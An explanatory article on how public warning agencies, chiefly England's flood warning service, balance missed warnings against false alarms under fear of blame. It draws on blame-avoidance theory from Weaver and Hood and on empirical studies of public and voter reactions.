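# Blame avoidance in agencies that issue warnings

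## Warning agencies and the two ways they can be wrong

A warning agency is a public body whose job includes telling others that a harm may be coming. Flood services are the clearest example. Intelligence services, public health agencies and drug regulators do similar work, as do some bodies that test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities. Such an agency can fail by staying silent before a harm or by warning of a harm that never comes. Political scientists who study blame avoidance, or how public officials try to escape blame, argue that the public punishes some failures more than others and that officials adjust to the punishment. If this is right, an official warning may reflect what the official could defend afterwards as well as what the official thinks will happen.

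Flood warnings in England illustrate the choice. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea, keeps a rota of Flood Warning Duty Officers, who volunteer on top of their ordinary jobs and stay on call for a week at a time. Their forecasts come from the Flood Forecasting Centre, which the Agency runs jointly with the Met Office, the national weather service. According to the Agency's *What happens at our flood forecasting centre* (2016), it issues a Flood Alert when flooding is possible and a Flood Warning when flooding is about to happen, so someone has to decide when a possible flood has become an imminent one.

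Suppose the officer has two versions of tonight's river forecast, a "best estimate" of what should happen and a "reasonable worst case" of what could. The computer model predicts that the river will overflow its banks. A simpler method, which estimates the peak at the town from the peak upstream, predicts that it won't. The rainfall is heavy but below the record. Warnings normally go out between half an hour and six hours ahead, so the officer can wait for the river gauges to show whether the town will flood, but waiting uses up time that residents need to move their parents and cars to safety.

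*Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?* (Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues, 2020) reports accounts of evenings like this from six of the Agency's duty officers, interviewed in pairs at three centres in the summer of 2018. Three were forecasters, who interpret the models, and three were warning officers, who decide what to send. One warning officer said that however many probabilities are passed along, the last person to receive them must either issue the warning or not. An Agency colleague picked the interviewees, and the researchers chose not to count how many held each opinion because the group was too small to support percentages. The interviews are good evidence of what the job feels like but poor evidence of how often anyone behaves in a particular way.

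### Four outcomes and who sees them

Two choices and two possible nights give four outcomes.

| Outcome | Warning? | Flood? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | Residents and emergency services who used the warning; reporters covering the flood |
| Miss | No | Yes | Victims, reporters, politicians, any later inquiry |
| False alarm | Yes | No | People who prepared for nothing; councils that paid staff to stand by |
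| Correct silence | No | No | Almost nobody outside the duty room |

When an agency fails to warn of a flood, people whose homes are flooded can say that nobody told them. People also notice a false alarm, but each of them has usually lost an evening or some overtime pay rather than a home. Even a correct warning can bring complaints if it comes too late to be useful.

Agencies get no thanks when they are right not to issue a warning, and they may not count those occasions. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Annual review 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that the highest risk on the daily forecast for emergency responders was green, the lowest of four colours, on more than half the days of the year. The review gives figures for the floods that forecasters caught and a rate for false alarms, but no figure for the quiet days on which they rightly raised no concern.

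Even misses are hard to count. According to the same review, forecasters predicted 74% of 412 river flooding impacts three days ahead for the year, and 37% of 669 for a rolling 36 months. These figures cannot come from one consistent count, because they imply about 305 correct predictions in the year and only about 248 in the 36 months, which should include that year. The review does not explain the discrepancy, and until it is explained an outsider cannot tell from either figure how often the Centre misses a river flood. The Centre also scores these forecasts by county, so a forecast can be a hit for the county but a false alarm for most of its households, whose streets stayed dry.

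A more serious problem with separating hits from false alarms is that some recorded false alarms are successes. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of warning in the US intelligence services, treats a warning as a communication meant to prompt a response that prevents or reduces harm. By that standard, the most successful warning is one after which nothing happens. The police arrest the plotters, or the town puts up temporary barriers and stays dry, and the public remembers the warning as unnecessary. A false alarm here means any warning that no harm follows, so the term includes these cases. Flood services have this problem less than most, because a gauge still shows how high the river stood against the barrier, while no similar measurement exists for an attack that the attackers called off.

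### Thresholds, and two kinds of judgment

The warning threshold is the probability of harm at which an agency issues a warning. An agency may have one without having written it down. The Environment Agency's guidelines told officers to base warnings on the best estimate, and Arnal and colleagues recommended that its procedures state how confident a forecast must be before officers take a given step. Without a number, officers follow habit. One warning officer described a town where staff will send an alert on rainfall alone and another where they generally wait for the river to rise, and attributed the difference to history and personalities. Some of the difference may be sound practice, since a small, steep river leaves less time to wait than a large, slow one.

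An agency overwarns when it issues warnings at a lower probability than the harm to society from missed events and false alarms justifies, and it underwarns when it waits for a higher one. Many false alarms therefore do not prove that an agency overwarns. If a missed flood drowns people and a needless warning takes an hour of each household's time, a sensible agency will accept many false alarms for each flood it catches. An agency that almost never raises a false alarm may be underwarning.

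Choosing a threshold for warnings is a different task from judging a probability. Probability judgments are accurate if they match how often events occur and separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Announcing the long-run average every day would meet only the first condition and help nobody. One of the forecasters imagined a fast-rising river for which one scenario in 100 would justify a warning. If the scenarios are equally plausible and the model behind them is good, the accurate judgment is a chance of about 1%, and the river should flood in about one of every hundred such cases. Whether 1% is enough to wake a town depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a missed flood, so an agency can get every probability right and still warn too often.

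A defensible judgment is one chosen because it could be justified to critics if things went wrong. Very often it is also the accurate judgment, since evidence is a good defence. The two differ when critics are likely to ask about something other than whether the probability was right. On the evening with 100 scenarios, an officer who stays silent can cite the guidelines and the 99 scenarios that support silence, while an officer who warns can cite the one that supports warning. Which officer is safer from blame depends on who questions the decision afterwards and what they ask.

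### What counts as blame

Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, give the conventional definition of blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility at a given point in time. Both parts are necessary, so people who accept that a flood was unforeseeable will not blame the forecaster for the harm it did. Both are also perceptions, so blame can rise or fall in the week after a flood while the facts of the flood stay the same. "Blame avoidance" can mean either trying to escape blame or succeeding, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

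Hood and colleagues measured blame by negative press coverage, arguing that it either reflects public opinion or frightens officeholders even when it doesn't. They studied personal scandals of four heads of government, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, so their measure applies more easily to a flood office than their findings do.

Under this definition, the two errors in the table differ in responsibility as well as harm. A miss does a lot of harm, but responsibility for it can be spread among the storm, the model, a blocked culvert and the council. A false alarm does much less harm, but the warning agency bears all the responsibility, because nothing happened except the warning. *The Politics and Governance of Blame*, a later overview of the field, lists bureaucratic complexity and relationships between several levels of government among the things that make responsibility hard to attribute,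 and flood warning has plenty of both. A forecast passes from the national centre to a regional forecaster, then to a warning officer and on to local authorities, and any of them may be held responsible. One of the warning officers interviewed in 2018 thought probabilistic forecasts would feel like everybody else pushing the decision down the line. The officer also expected some local authorities to resent such forecasts, because the public would blame them "either way": for spending money if no flood came, and for spending too little if one did.

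Hood argues in *The Blame Game*, however, that blame can help establish who was responsible, and that some ways of avoiding it do good. An officer who keeps careful notes for fear of an inquiry, for instance, produces a useful record whatever the motive.

The theory began with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argued that elected politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver drew on existing research into voters, and his claim fitted psychologists' findings about how people weigh losses. For some years afterwards, the idea was used mostly in studies of welfare cuts. From about 2001, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, was the main figure in extending it to regulators and officials. An early study, *Risk regulation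 under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001), examined how organisations in six British systems for regulating risks responded to demands for more openness. Only three of the six had come under much pressure. Their responses varied, though the overall pattern partly fitted a sequence of defensive steps in which preventing blame was a central concern. This is limited evidence about warning agencies, because it rests on three cases and concerns demands for openness rather than a failure to warn of a flood. Hood's later work sorts the defences into presentation, organisation and operating rules. Duty officers do not stand for election, so Weaver's argument about voters applies to a flood office only if something passes the pressure on to its staff.

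### The claim, and why its direction is uncertain

The claim to be tested is that officials who expect more blame for one kind of error than for the other will adjust their threshold for warning to make that error less likely, and will prefer a judgment they can defend to the one most likely to be right. In the familiar version, officials expect more blame for misses, so they warn too often.

Two duty officers' accounts give that version some support. One forecaster said that after the Boxing Day floods of 2015 some areas were "jumpy" at the next high water and anxious not to be caught out again. A warning officer described political and reputational pressure to be seen to act early, and saw a danger that the Agency's motto, "think big, act early, be visible", would lead it to send out warnings when the risk was low. These are two people's recollections, and neither shows that a particular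 warning should not have been issued.

A third officer in the same interviews described pressure in the other direction. The officer had always been told to act on what the river was doing, not on the forecast, and believed that a message based on a forecast would score badly if no flood followed. Arnal and colleagues point out that the Agency does not formally mark its officers, but it does keep a database that scores each warning on whether flooding occurred and whether the warning came too late, among other things. An officer might understandably take these scores personally. They also cite earlier research on the European Flood Awareness System, which sends alerts to national forecasting agencies. That research found that users worried others would hold them responsible for alerts that proved wrong.

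*Business Risk Management in Government*, a London School of Economics paper, mentions the accusation that public bodies, especially in regulation, prefer errors of commission (acting against a risk that was not there) to errors of omission. It cites writers on both sides of the argument. The accusation is itself a kind of blame, so an agency that hears it often enough has a reason to warn less.

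The Flood Forecasting Centre's own figures also don't look like those of a service that warns at everything. In 2024–25 its Flood Outlook, which covers six to thirty days ahead, caught about 40% of minor floods, with a false alarm rate of 15%. If that rate is the share of forecasts that no flood followed, then for every 100 minor floods the Outlook missed 60 and raised about seven false alarms. The Centre concluded that it should have forecast more events. The misses could reflect underwarning, but they could equally reflect the difficulty of forecasting a thunderstorm three weeks ahead. The Outlook also informs planners at long range, where an error probably attracts less anger than a failure to warn a town the night before.

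Explanations other than fear of blame are also possible. An agency may warn at low probabilities because the potential harm is great enough to justify it. It may also be following professional doctrine. Proctor describes a warning mindset that attends to possibilities over probabilities, whereas analysts usually look for the most likely account. Or its forecasts may be poor. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what probability the officer was working with when deciding and compare it with the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed event. When Arnal and colleagues wrote, the Environment Agency's database of past warnings recorded how the warnings turned out, but not the state of the catchment or the forecast the officer had at the time.

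## Why officials fear blame more than they value credit

Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, a tendency political scientists call negativity bias. In his 1986 article, Kent Weaver worked out how this bias affects the choices of elected politicians.

Weaver argued that politicians want to adopt policies they think are good, get credit for popular decisions, and escape blame for unpopular ones. Many decisions serve all three motives. The motives conflict when a policy helps some constituents and hurts others, and which one prevails then depends on how the voters on each side will react.

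Suppose a politician backs a measure that gives £100 to each of 1,000 households and takes £100 from each of another 1,000. Under negativity bias, the losers are more likely to notice the change, resent it and remember it at the next election, so the politician loses votes even though the gains equal the losses. The politician may still lose votes if each winning household gets £110. A politician who understands this will turn down some policies that would leave constituents better off overall.

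Weaver sorted decisions in a two-by-two table, according to whether their benefits and costs each fall heavily on an identifiable group or are spread thinly over everybody. A flood barrier for one town, paid for by taxpayers nationwide, has concentrated benefits and thinly spread costs, and politicians gladly claim credit for it. Withdrawing a subsidy from one industry to save every taxpayer a few pence has concentrated costs and thinly spread benefits, and it invites blame. When both benefits and costs are thinly spread, few voters care, and the politician is free to do what seems right.

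The hardest decisions are those whose benefits and losses both fall on particular groups. Opening a sluice, for example, might save one village by flooding another. A politician who gave credit and blame equal weight would compare the number of houses in each. Weaver expected most officeholders to think first about the village they would flood, because he thought they minimise blame first and then pursue credit or good policy with whatever freedom remains. The same pressure arises when every option hurts some constituents, as in a round of spending cuts, and when constituents agree so firmly on an issue that anyone who votes the other way stands out. Weaver also described eight strategies for escaping blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda and finding a scapegoat.

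The table suggests why a flood agency might expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm. A miss hurts households that live in the same few streets and can easily find one another and a reporter, while the losses from a false alarm are usually spread thinly. But the pattern can reverse. If an agency tells visitors to leave a seaside resort on a bank holiday and the storm turns away, the hoteliers lose a weekend's income, and they are at least as well organised as the flood victims. Weaver's reasoning therefore implies that agencies will be more cautious about whichever error hurts a concentrated group, which isn't always the miss. Negativity bias explains why an agency would care more about its mistakes than its successes, but it doesn't by itself explain why the agency would fear one error more than the other, because both are losses.

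### What voters punish and reward

Weaver took part of his evidence from American elections. Bloom and Price had found in 1975 that the president's party lost votes in congressional elections when the economy declined but did not gain votes when it improved. Kernell found in 1977 that people who disapproved of the president were more likely than those who approved to vote in midterm elections and to base their vote on that opinion. Both findings support the asymmetry between blame and credit. But they concern a president's general record, which voters have years to judge, and people may not react the same way to an agency that fails to warn of one flood.

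Natural disasters are closer to the work of a warning agency, and they suit research because politicians don't control where disasters strike. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for nationwide swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, mostly direct payments after a disaster, but not for preparedness spending, such as flood control, firefighter training or earthquake planning. When Healy and Malhotra repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different election each time, the estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative in four runs and never distinguishable from zero.

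The public ignored spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent five cents, or one cent excluding new fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

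These results only partly fit Weaver's theory. Voters did give generous credit, but they gave it for help they could see. Healy and Malhotra offer several possible reasons. A family that receives a cheque knows what its position would be without the money, but nobody can observe the flood that a levee prevented, and the levee may not prevent one until after the president who paid for it has left office. Warnings that prevent the harm altogether have the same problem. But residents who move their cars and then watch water fill the street can see how the warning helped them.

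Officials at a regional office of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the US government's disaster response, told the same researchers that the growing emphasis on relief came partly from criticism after events such as the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Critics had focused on failures to help victims afterwards. Only two officials gave interviews, and relief would probably have grown anyway if voters were rewarding it. Still, by their account the agency responded to the failure it had been criticised for, regardless of whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

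Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents rewarded a hypothetical governor running for re-election more for spending on prevention than for spending on relief. People give up nothing by favoring prevention in a survey, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

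The most likely reason this differs from the election results is that voters lack information. Respondents knew about the governor's spending because the questionnaire described it, while few real voters could name a flood-control grant in their own county. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. They also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. The legislators' mistake matters as much for blame avoidance as the public's actual opinion, because officials act on the reaction they expect. They can go on expecting it for years if they never give the public a chance to react differently.

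### Blame for an attack and the chance of one

An agency that warns only when the probability justifies it will sometimes have to explain why it didn't warn of a disaster that it judged unlikely. It can say that it judged the odds correctly, but this defence works only if critics care about the odds.

Psychologists have found two biases that can lead people to blame officials for reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) reviews the evidence for both. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, people blamed a driver more when an accident was more severe, although the driver had behaved identically. Hastie, Schkade and Payne found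 in 1999 that citizens eligible for jury service were much more likely to call a railroad accident foreseeable, and the railroad negligent, when they judged it in hindsight.

Hindsight bias makes both misses and false alarms look more foolish than they were, because people judge an event as more probable once it has happened and less probable once it has not. An officer who warned of a flood that never came appears to have panicked, just as one who stayed silent before a flood appears to have ignored an obvious danger. The difference in blame between the two errors therefore has to come from something else, most plausibly the size of the harm.

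McGraw and colleagues tested how much the likelihood of an attack affects the blame for failing to prevent it. They asked 111 Princeton undergraduates how much they would blame the government for attacks on six American landmarks, including the Empire State Building and the Golden Gate Bridge. The attackers would use a hijacked aircraft, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. An hour later, after unrelated questionnaires, the same students rated how likely a terrorist organisation was to attempt each attack.

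| Means of attack | Average blame (0 to 6) | Average perceived likelihood (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked aircraft | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |

The students thought the truck bomb was the most likely of the three and blamed the government least for it. The difference in blame between the aircraft and the truck was modest, about a third of the typical spread among students' answers. Across students, correlations between blame and perceived likelihood ranged from 0.06 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so students who thought an attack more likely blamed the government only slightly more for it. A closer test is whether the more likely of the 18 combinations of weapon and landmark attracted more blame. That correlation was −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero.

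This is not necessarily a bias. After September 2001, Americans knew that the federal government screened airline passengers, whereas nobody screens every truck that passes a bridge. If blame depends on responsibility as well as avoidable harm, it is reasonable to blame the government more for a hijacking than for a truck attack. McGraw and colleagues considered this possibility, and in a later study they asked people how easily the government could prevent each attack. The answers had no clear relationship with blame. But the twelve attacks in that study did not include a hijacking, and people rated them all as about equally hard to stop, so the study does not rule out this explanation for the difference between the aircraft and the truck.

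The students' answers also don't match what people endorse in principle. In a pilot study, 55% of 60 undergraduates said the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget by balancing the likelihood of attacks against their consequences. Almost none thought it should concentrate on the attacks the public would blame it for most.

In the second study, McGraw and colleagues surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work involves weighing probabilities. They recruited 323 members, of whom 293 finished the survey. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the rest rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then said how much priority each attack should have in the department's budget. On average, the analysts' budget priorities had a correlation of 0.63 with blame and 0.23 with likelihood. Among analysts with a doctorate and at least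 ten years' experience, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.20. Their training evidently didn't lead them to apply its methods unprompted, although they may have answered a volunteer survey with less care than they take at work.

In the third study, separate groups drawn from 115 adults on an online panel rated twelve attacks from the government's planning scenarios, ranging from a cyber attack on the financial system to a nuclear device in a large city. Blame and budget priority were again correlated, at 0.79. Both also followed severity closely, and when the researchers controlled for severity, the remaining link between blame and budget was not statistically significant. The simplest interpretation is that people want to spend most on the worst attacks and would also be angriest about them, so the correlation is not good evidence that expected blame drives budgets.

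It is reasonable to give weight to severity, but a mistake to ignore likelihood. Perceived likelihood correlated at about −0.4 with both blame and budget priority, so people tended, if anything, to give less priority to the attacks they thought more likely. With only twelve attacks, these correlations could be due to chance.

The fourth study bears most directly on a warning agency. McGraw and colleagues showed the twelve attacks to 180 adults and gave half of them a ranking of the attacks from most to least likely, attributed to terrorism experts but actually produced by 20 members of the same survey population. People who saw the ranking gave higher budget priority to the likelier attacks, with a correlation of 0.67, while the priorities of those who did not see it had no relationship with the ranks. Blame had no relationship with the ranking in either group. Telling the public that an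 attack is unlikely may therefore persuade people to accept a smaller budget without protecting officials from blame if the attack happens.

This result is suggestive at best. Each group contained about 18 people, and the change in budget priorities only just passed a lenient statistical test. Participants also saw the attacks ranked by likelihood, without probabilities. "The least likely of twelve" is a poor excuse, since that attack might still be quite probable. A department that could show it had put the chance at one in a million might receive less blame, but the study did not test this.

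The findings nonetheless raise a problem for the duty officer who issues no warning because the town stays dry in 99 of 100 scenarios. If households respond to a flood as the participants responded to an imagined attack, they will give little weight to those 99 scenarios. A professional inquiry might give them more. McGraw and colleagues suggest appointing counter-terrorism officials for life or for fixed terms, as judges are, so that they could follow the probabilities without fear of political pressure. They acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or analyse actual decisions.

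### Misses and false alarms side by side

All four of those studies asked about failures to prevent an attack, so they measured blame for something like a failure to warn, without comparing it with blame for a false alarm. The claim that agencies overwarn needs evidence about both. *Which forecast errors matter most?* (Sauter and Wapler, 2026) provides some evidence about false alarms, collected at two open days at the German Meteorological Service, in Offenbach in 2024 and Hamburg in 2025.

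Visitors read stories on posters, each describing a leisure plan, a forecast of rain or thunderstorms, and the weather that followed. They graded the forecast on the German school scale, from 1 for excellent to 6 for insufficient, and dropped their votes into ballot boxes. The eight stories formed four pairs. In one story of each pair, people cancelled their plans because of a forecast of bad weather that did not arrive as forecast. In the other, they went ahead and the weather was worse than they expected.

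| What the forecast got wrong | Plans cancelled needlessly | Caught out by the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Persistence | 3.46 | 4.35 |

Visitors graded the misses worse than the false alarms in every pair, with an average of 3.85 against 3.36. The difference for timing is so small that it may mean nothing. The largest difference was for rain that people expected to stop and start but that kept falling, and it comes from the Hamburg event alone.

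Visitors cast 1,424 votes across the two events, but the number of voters is unknown because each person could grade as many stories as they liked. People who spend a Saturday at a weather service are probably more interested in forecasting than most, and each event displayed its posters in a fixed order, which may have affected how visitors compared the stories. Sauter and Wapler acknowledge these limits and call for representative samples. But the four stories they used at both events got similar grades each time, differing by at most about a third of a grade.

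The surveys are useful because the stakes in each pair are similar, and the worst outcome is a spoiled outing. If visitors still grade misses more harshly, the preference doesn't depend on catastrophe. But getting soaked is arguably worse than staying at home for no reason, so the grades may simply measure how unpleasant each afternoon was. A school scale also has no zero, so a half-grade difference can't show that people resent a miss, say, twice as much as a false alarm. An agency would need such a ratio to know how far blame should move its threshold.

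The result may also not extend to serious warnings, because the visitors graded a forecast and did not say whether anybody deserved blame for it. After a real flood, the gap could be much wider because the harm is much greater, or it could be narrower if people accept that the storm was hard to predict. Someone who has been through five needless evacuations may judge the sixth more harshly than a visitor judges a single story on a poster.

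### How public anger reaches an unelected official

The blame that respondents assign to the government on a scale from 0 to 6 may not affect an official's threshold for issuing a warning. For that to happen, the blame has to reach someone with power over the duty officer, that person has to use the power, and the officer has to anticipate this before deciding whether to warn. Any of these steps could fail. Some of the studies by McGraw and colleagues included students, who aren't typical voters, but the decision analysts and the adults on the online panel showed much the same pattern. A bigger limitation is that all of them rated imaginary attacks, and their ratings had no consequences for themselves or for any official.

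Politicians may be part of the reason officials fear blame more than they value credit. Donaldson (2018), in *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, reports experiments in which Nielsen and Moynihan showed Danish politicians performance data and asked them about the responsibility of public managers. The data made the politicians more willing to hold managers responsible for poor results, but not for good ones. Nielsen and Moynihan conclude that bureaucrats who understand this have reason to avoid low scores and little reason to pursue high ones.

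This is the best evidence so far that negativity bias can affect people who never stand for election. If managers at the Environment Agency read its database of past flood warnings with the same bias, an officer would lose from a badly scored warning and gain almost nothing from a good one. However, the experiments concerned education, and they measured how politicians assigned responsibility in a survey, not whether they punished anyone. When told that teachers' unions distrusted the data, left-wing politicians became less likely to blame education officials for poor results, but conservative politicians did not. A warning agency supported by respected scientists or emergency services may likewise face less blame than its record alone would bring.

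Many people in the United States might pass on the public's anger. McGraw and colleagues cite a count of 108 congressional committees and subcommittees that oversee the Department of Homeland Security. They suspect that anticipated blame helps to explain why the government spends so heavily on protecting air travel. That is reasonable, but another reason might be that the 2001 attacks showed how much harm a hijacking can do.

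The desire for credit can be hard to distinguish from the fear of blame. The research note *On credit and blame* (2017) treats the two as separate motives and criticises scholars for constantly invoking both without a settled idea of what either means. It mentions overly positive policy evaluations among the behaviour that researchers have linked to credit and blame. An official might commission such an evaluation to win praise or to forestall criticism, and the document would look the same either way.

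Early warnings are ambiguous in the same way. An agency that warns at a low probability may be afraid of missing a flood, or its officials may want credit for warning first, even if nobody would blame them for a delay. A researcher who found that an agency overwarns would therefore still have to show that fear of blame was the cause. Researchers could ask officials, but officials may not know their own motives or may prefer not to say. A better test would be whether the warning threshold changes after a public scandal over a miss and after one over a false alarm. If officials mainly seek credit, a scandal should matter less to them than a well-publicised success.

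The note also urges researchers to study blame from the public's point of view as well as the official's, and to treat it as part of how public actions gain legitimacy, not only as a hazard that politicians manage. On that view, an official who worries about criticism isn't necessarily being selfish. A flood service needs people to believe its next warning, and a badly handled missed flood can damage that belief. Concern for the agency's standing and concern for one's own job may lead to the same decision about whether to warn, so even a change in the warning threshold after a scandal doesn't show which concern caused it.

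Officials who expect blame may not always benefit from passing it on. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, ran survey experiments on how the public responds to elected executives after a crisis. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more support than those who shifted it to others, apparently because people saw them as better leaders. They would still have done better to avoid the crisis altogether, so officials still have an incentive to prevent blame in advance.

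It is unclear how far Miller and Reeves' result applies inside a warning agency. A mayor who says "this was my decision" can gain a reputation for leadership and use it in an election. A duty officer on a volunteer rota usually has neither a public platform nor an election to win. After a missed flood, a minister or the head of the agency will make the statement, and can either accept the blame on everyone's behalf or say that the officer on call that night did not follow the procedure.

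## How agencies avoid blame through presentation, organisation and rules

In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorts blame avoidance strategies into three types. Presentational strategies change how people see a failure, as when a minister blames the officer on call after a flood. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible for a failure, as when the minister hands responsibility for warnings to another body before the flood. Policy strategies change what officials do and how they do it, as when the minister approves a procedure in advance that officers can cite afterwards. "Agency" here refers to the assignment of responsibility, so any public body can use an agency strategy.

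Not everyone can use all three strategies. The head of a flood service can reorganise it, while a duty officer can only follow the procedure more or less closely. Hood therefore distinguishes between senior officeholders, front-line staff, the managers and auditors between them, and the patients, reporters and lobbyists outside. Each group has reasons to shift blame to another. In his review of Hood's book, the politics professor Andrew Massey highlights its claim that front-line staff expect everyone above them to blame an accident on the individual who made the error.

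The three families classify behaviour, but they don't show how common it is. According to Page and McLean's British Academy memoir of Hood, he tended to devise typologies alone and do empirical research with colleagues. The exam study described below is one of those joint projects.

### Changing how people see a failure

Blame requires both avoidable harm and responsibility, and an official can dispute either. A flood service accused of a false alarm can publish gauge readings showing that the river came within a few centimetres of the defences, and argue that the warning was not a mistake. After a flood it failed to warn about, the service cannot credibly deny the harm, so a spokesperson is more likely to dispute responsibility by saying that the storm turned in its last hour or that the council had not cleared the drains.

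Hood calls this winning the argument. Officials can also try to avoid the argument. They might announce new river gauges on the day critics publish their report, say as little as possible until reporters lose interest, or apologise early, hoping people will consider the matter closed.

Whether these strategies work depends partly on who is speaking. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, note that people use an official's popularity and trustworthiness as a shortcut for judging the official's account. Good access to the media and information that nobody else has also help. A scientific agency may be widely trusted, but the officer who made the decision may not be allowed to speak to reporters.

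Presentational strategies fail when outsiders can check the claim. If a warning service insists that it warned people in time, but residents' phones show that the message arrived after the flooding began, the service will have to explain both the late message and the false statement. Fewer people may also believe its next warning. Keeping quiet is difficult too, because the service may have to warn people about another storm within a week.

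An inquiry lets a minister announce a response without settling who was responsible. *Stories of Crises, Causes, and Culprits* points out that the wording of an inquiry's terms of reference can leave some people and causes out of the investigation. For example, if the terms cover only what the flood service did on the night of the flood, the inquiry won't examine the officials who refused the service's request for more gauges two years earlier.

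### Changing who is responsible

Agency strategies need formal authority over who does what, and they work best when officials adopt them before anything goes wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who often rely on expert commissions when deciding on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals. The officials still bear political responsibility, but if a released prisoner commits another crime, they can say they followed the experts' advice. A minister who leaves flood warnings to an independent service can give parliament a similar answer.

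Besides delegating, an official can avoid blame by reorganising the bodies involved, forming a partnership or hiring a contractor. Massey explains how outsourcing, numerical targets and devolved responsibilities can give senior policymakers deniability. After an accident, they can blame the contractor or the local manager, even if their own decisions about budgets and training helped cause it.

Partnerships can make responsibility especially hard to trace. Suppose the weather service, the river authority and the emergency services issue a joint flood risk assessment each day, and none of them may change it alone. One evening the assessment is "low" and a town floods. The weather service says it supplied the rainfall figures but didn't choose the rating. The river authority says all three bodies chose it, and the emergency services say they relied on the scientists. All of these statements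 could be true. An inquiry may conclude that "the system" failed, and a forecaster who argued for "medium" may find no record of it.

A joint assessment may still be the best way to forecast a flood. England's Flood Forecasting Centre is a joint body, and an obvious reason is that forecasters need to understand both the weather and the rivers. Its joint structure alone doesn't show whether its founders also wanted to share the blame.

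Delegation protects officials from blame, but according to Hinterleitner and Sager, officials who delegate usually lose the chance to claim credit if things go well, which gradually reduces their political capital. They can't delegate every task, so they have to guess which ones are most likely to cause trouble. Subordinates and neighbouring departments may refuse to take on the risk. Officials also have to delegate before a failure happens, because a reorganisation that a minister rushes through during a scandal has little credibility.

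### Changing what officials do

Policy strategies affect the warning itself. The most familiar is to follow a protocol. Suppose a flood service gives its officers a checklist with three conditions: the forecast is for more than 40 millimetres of rain in six hours, the ground is saturated, and the river is above a marked level. If all three hold, the officer issues a Flood Warning, and if two hold, a Flood Alert. The officer's judgment matters much less, and whatever happens that night, the officer can use the completed form to show that they followed the protocol.

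A completed checklist gives less protection if the checklist itself was bad. If a blocked culvert floods the town when the ground is dry, the officer can show that the rules didn't mention culverts, and critics will blame whoever wrote the rules. A checklist also makes it riskier to use judgment. An officer who sees the blocked culvert and issues a warning the rules don't call for loses the checklist's protection, and will look foolish if the town doesn't flood.

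Officials can also avoid blame by deciding as a group, which Hood calls herding. If five forecasters agree on a conference call not to issue a warning, critics will find it hard to single one of them out. The call may also improve the decision, because one forecaster may know the river better than the others. But the group can still be wrong, and after a miss an inquiry may criticise the whole office instead of one person.

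Agencies can also pass the risk to individuals. A flood warning service might publish a 20% chance of flooding tonight and recommend nothing. If a family stays at home and the river rises, the service can say that the family had the figure and made its own choice. A farmer who knows how long it takes to move cattle off low ground might prefer the figure to a simple warning. The figure alone isn't much help to someone who has no car, or who takes 20% to mean that nothing will happen. Critics will then ask why the experts didn't recommend leaving if they thought people should.

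Finally, an agency can decline to act or advise. A flood service might stop forecasting floods in individual streets after cloudbursts because it can't do so reliably. This may be honest, but it protects a warning agency from blame less than it would protect most other public bodies, because people expect warnings from it. The service has a better defence if it can show that it told the public beforehand which floods it would not forecast.

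### Weaver's strategies without an election

Weaver described his eight strategies for elected politicians some years before Hood worked out the three families. The strategies roughly fit the families, and several fit more than one.

| Weaver's strategy | What the politician does | Hood's family | Can an unelected official use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a choice that would hurt somebody from coming up for decision | Policy | Sometimes, by not assessing a hazard, though nobody can keep a storm off the agenda |
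| Redefine the issue | Finds a new option that hides or spreads the losses | Presentational or policy | Yes, for example by issuing a vague "advisory" in place of a warning |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends more to protect a group from a loss | Policy | Rarely, because ministers control the budget |
| Pass the buck | Makes somebody else take the painful decision | Agency | Yes |
| Find a scapegoat | Says that somebody else caused the loss | Presentational | Sometimes, though blaming a minister in public is dangerous |
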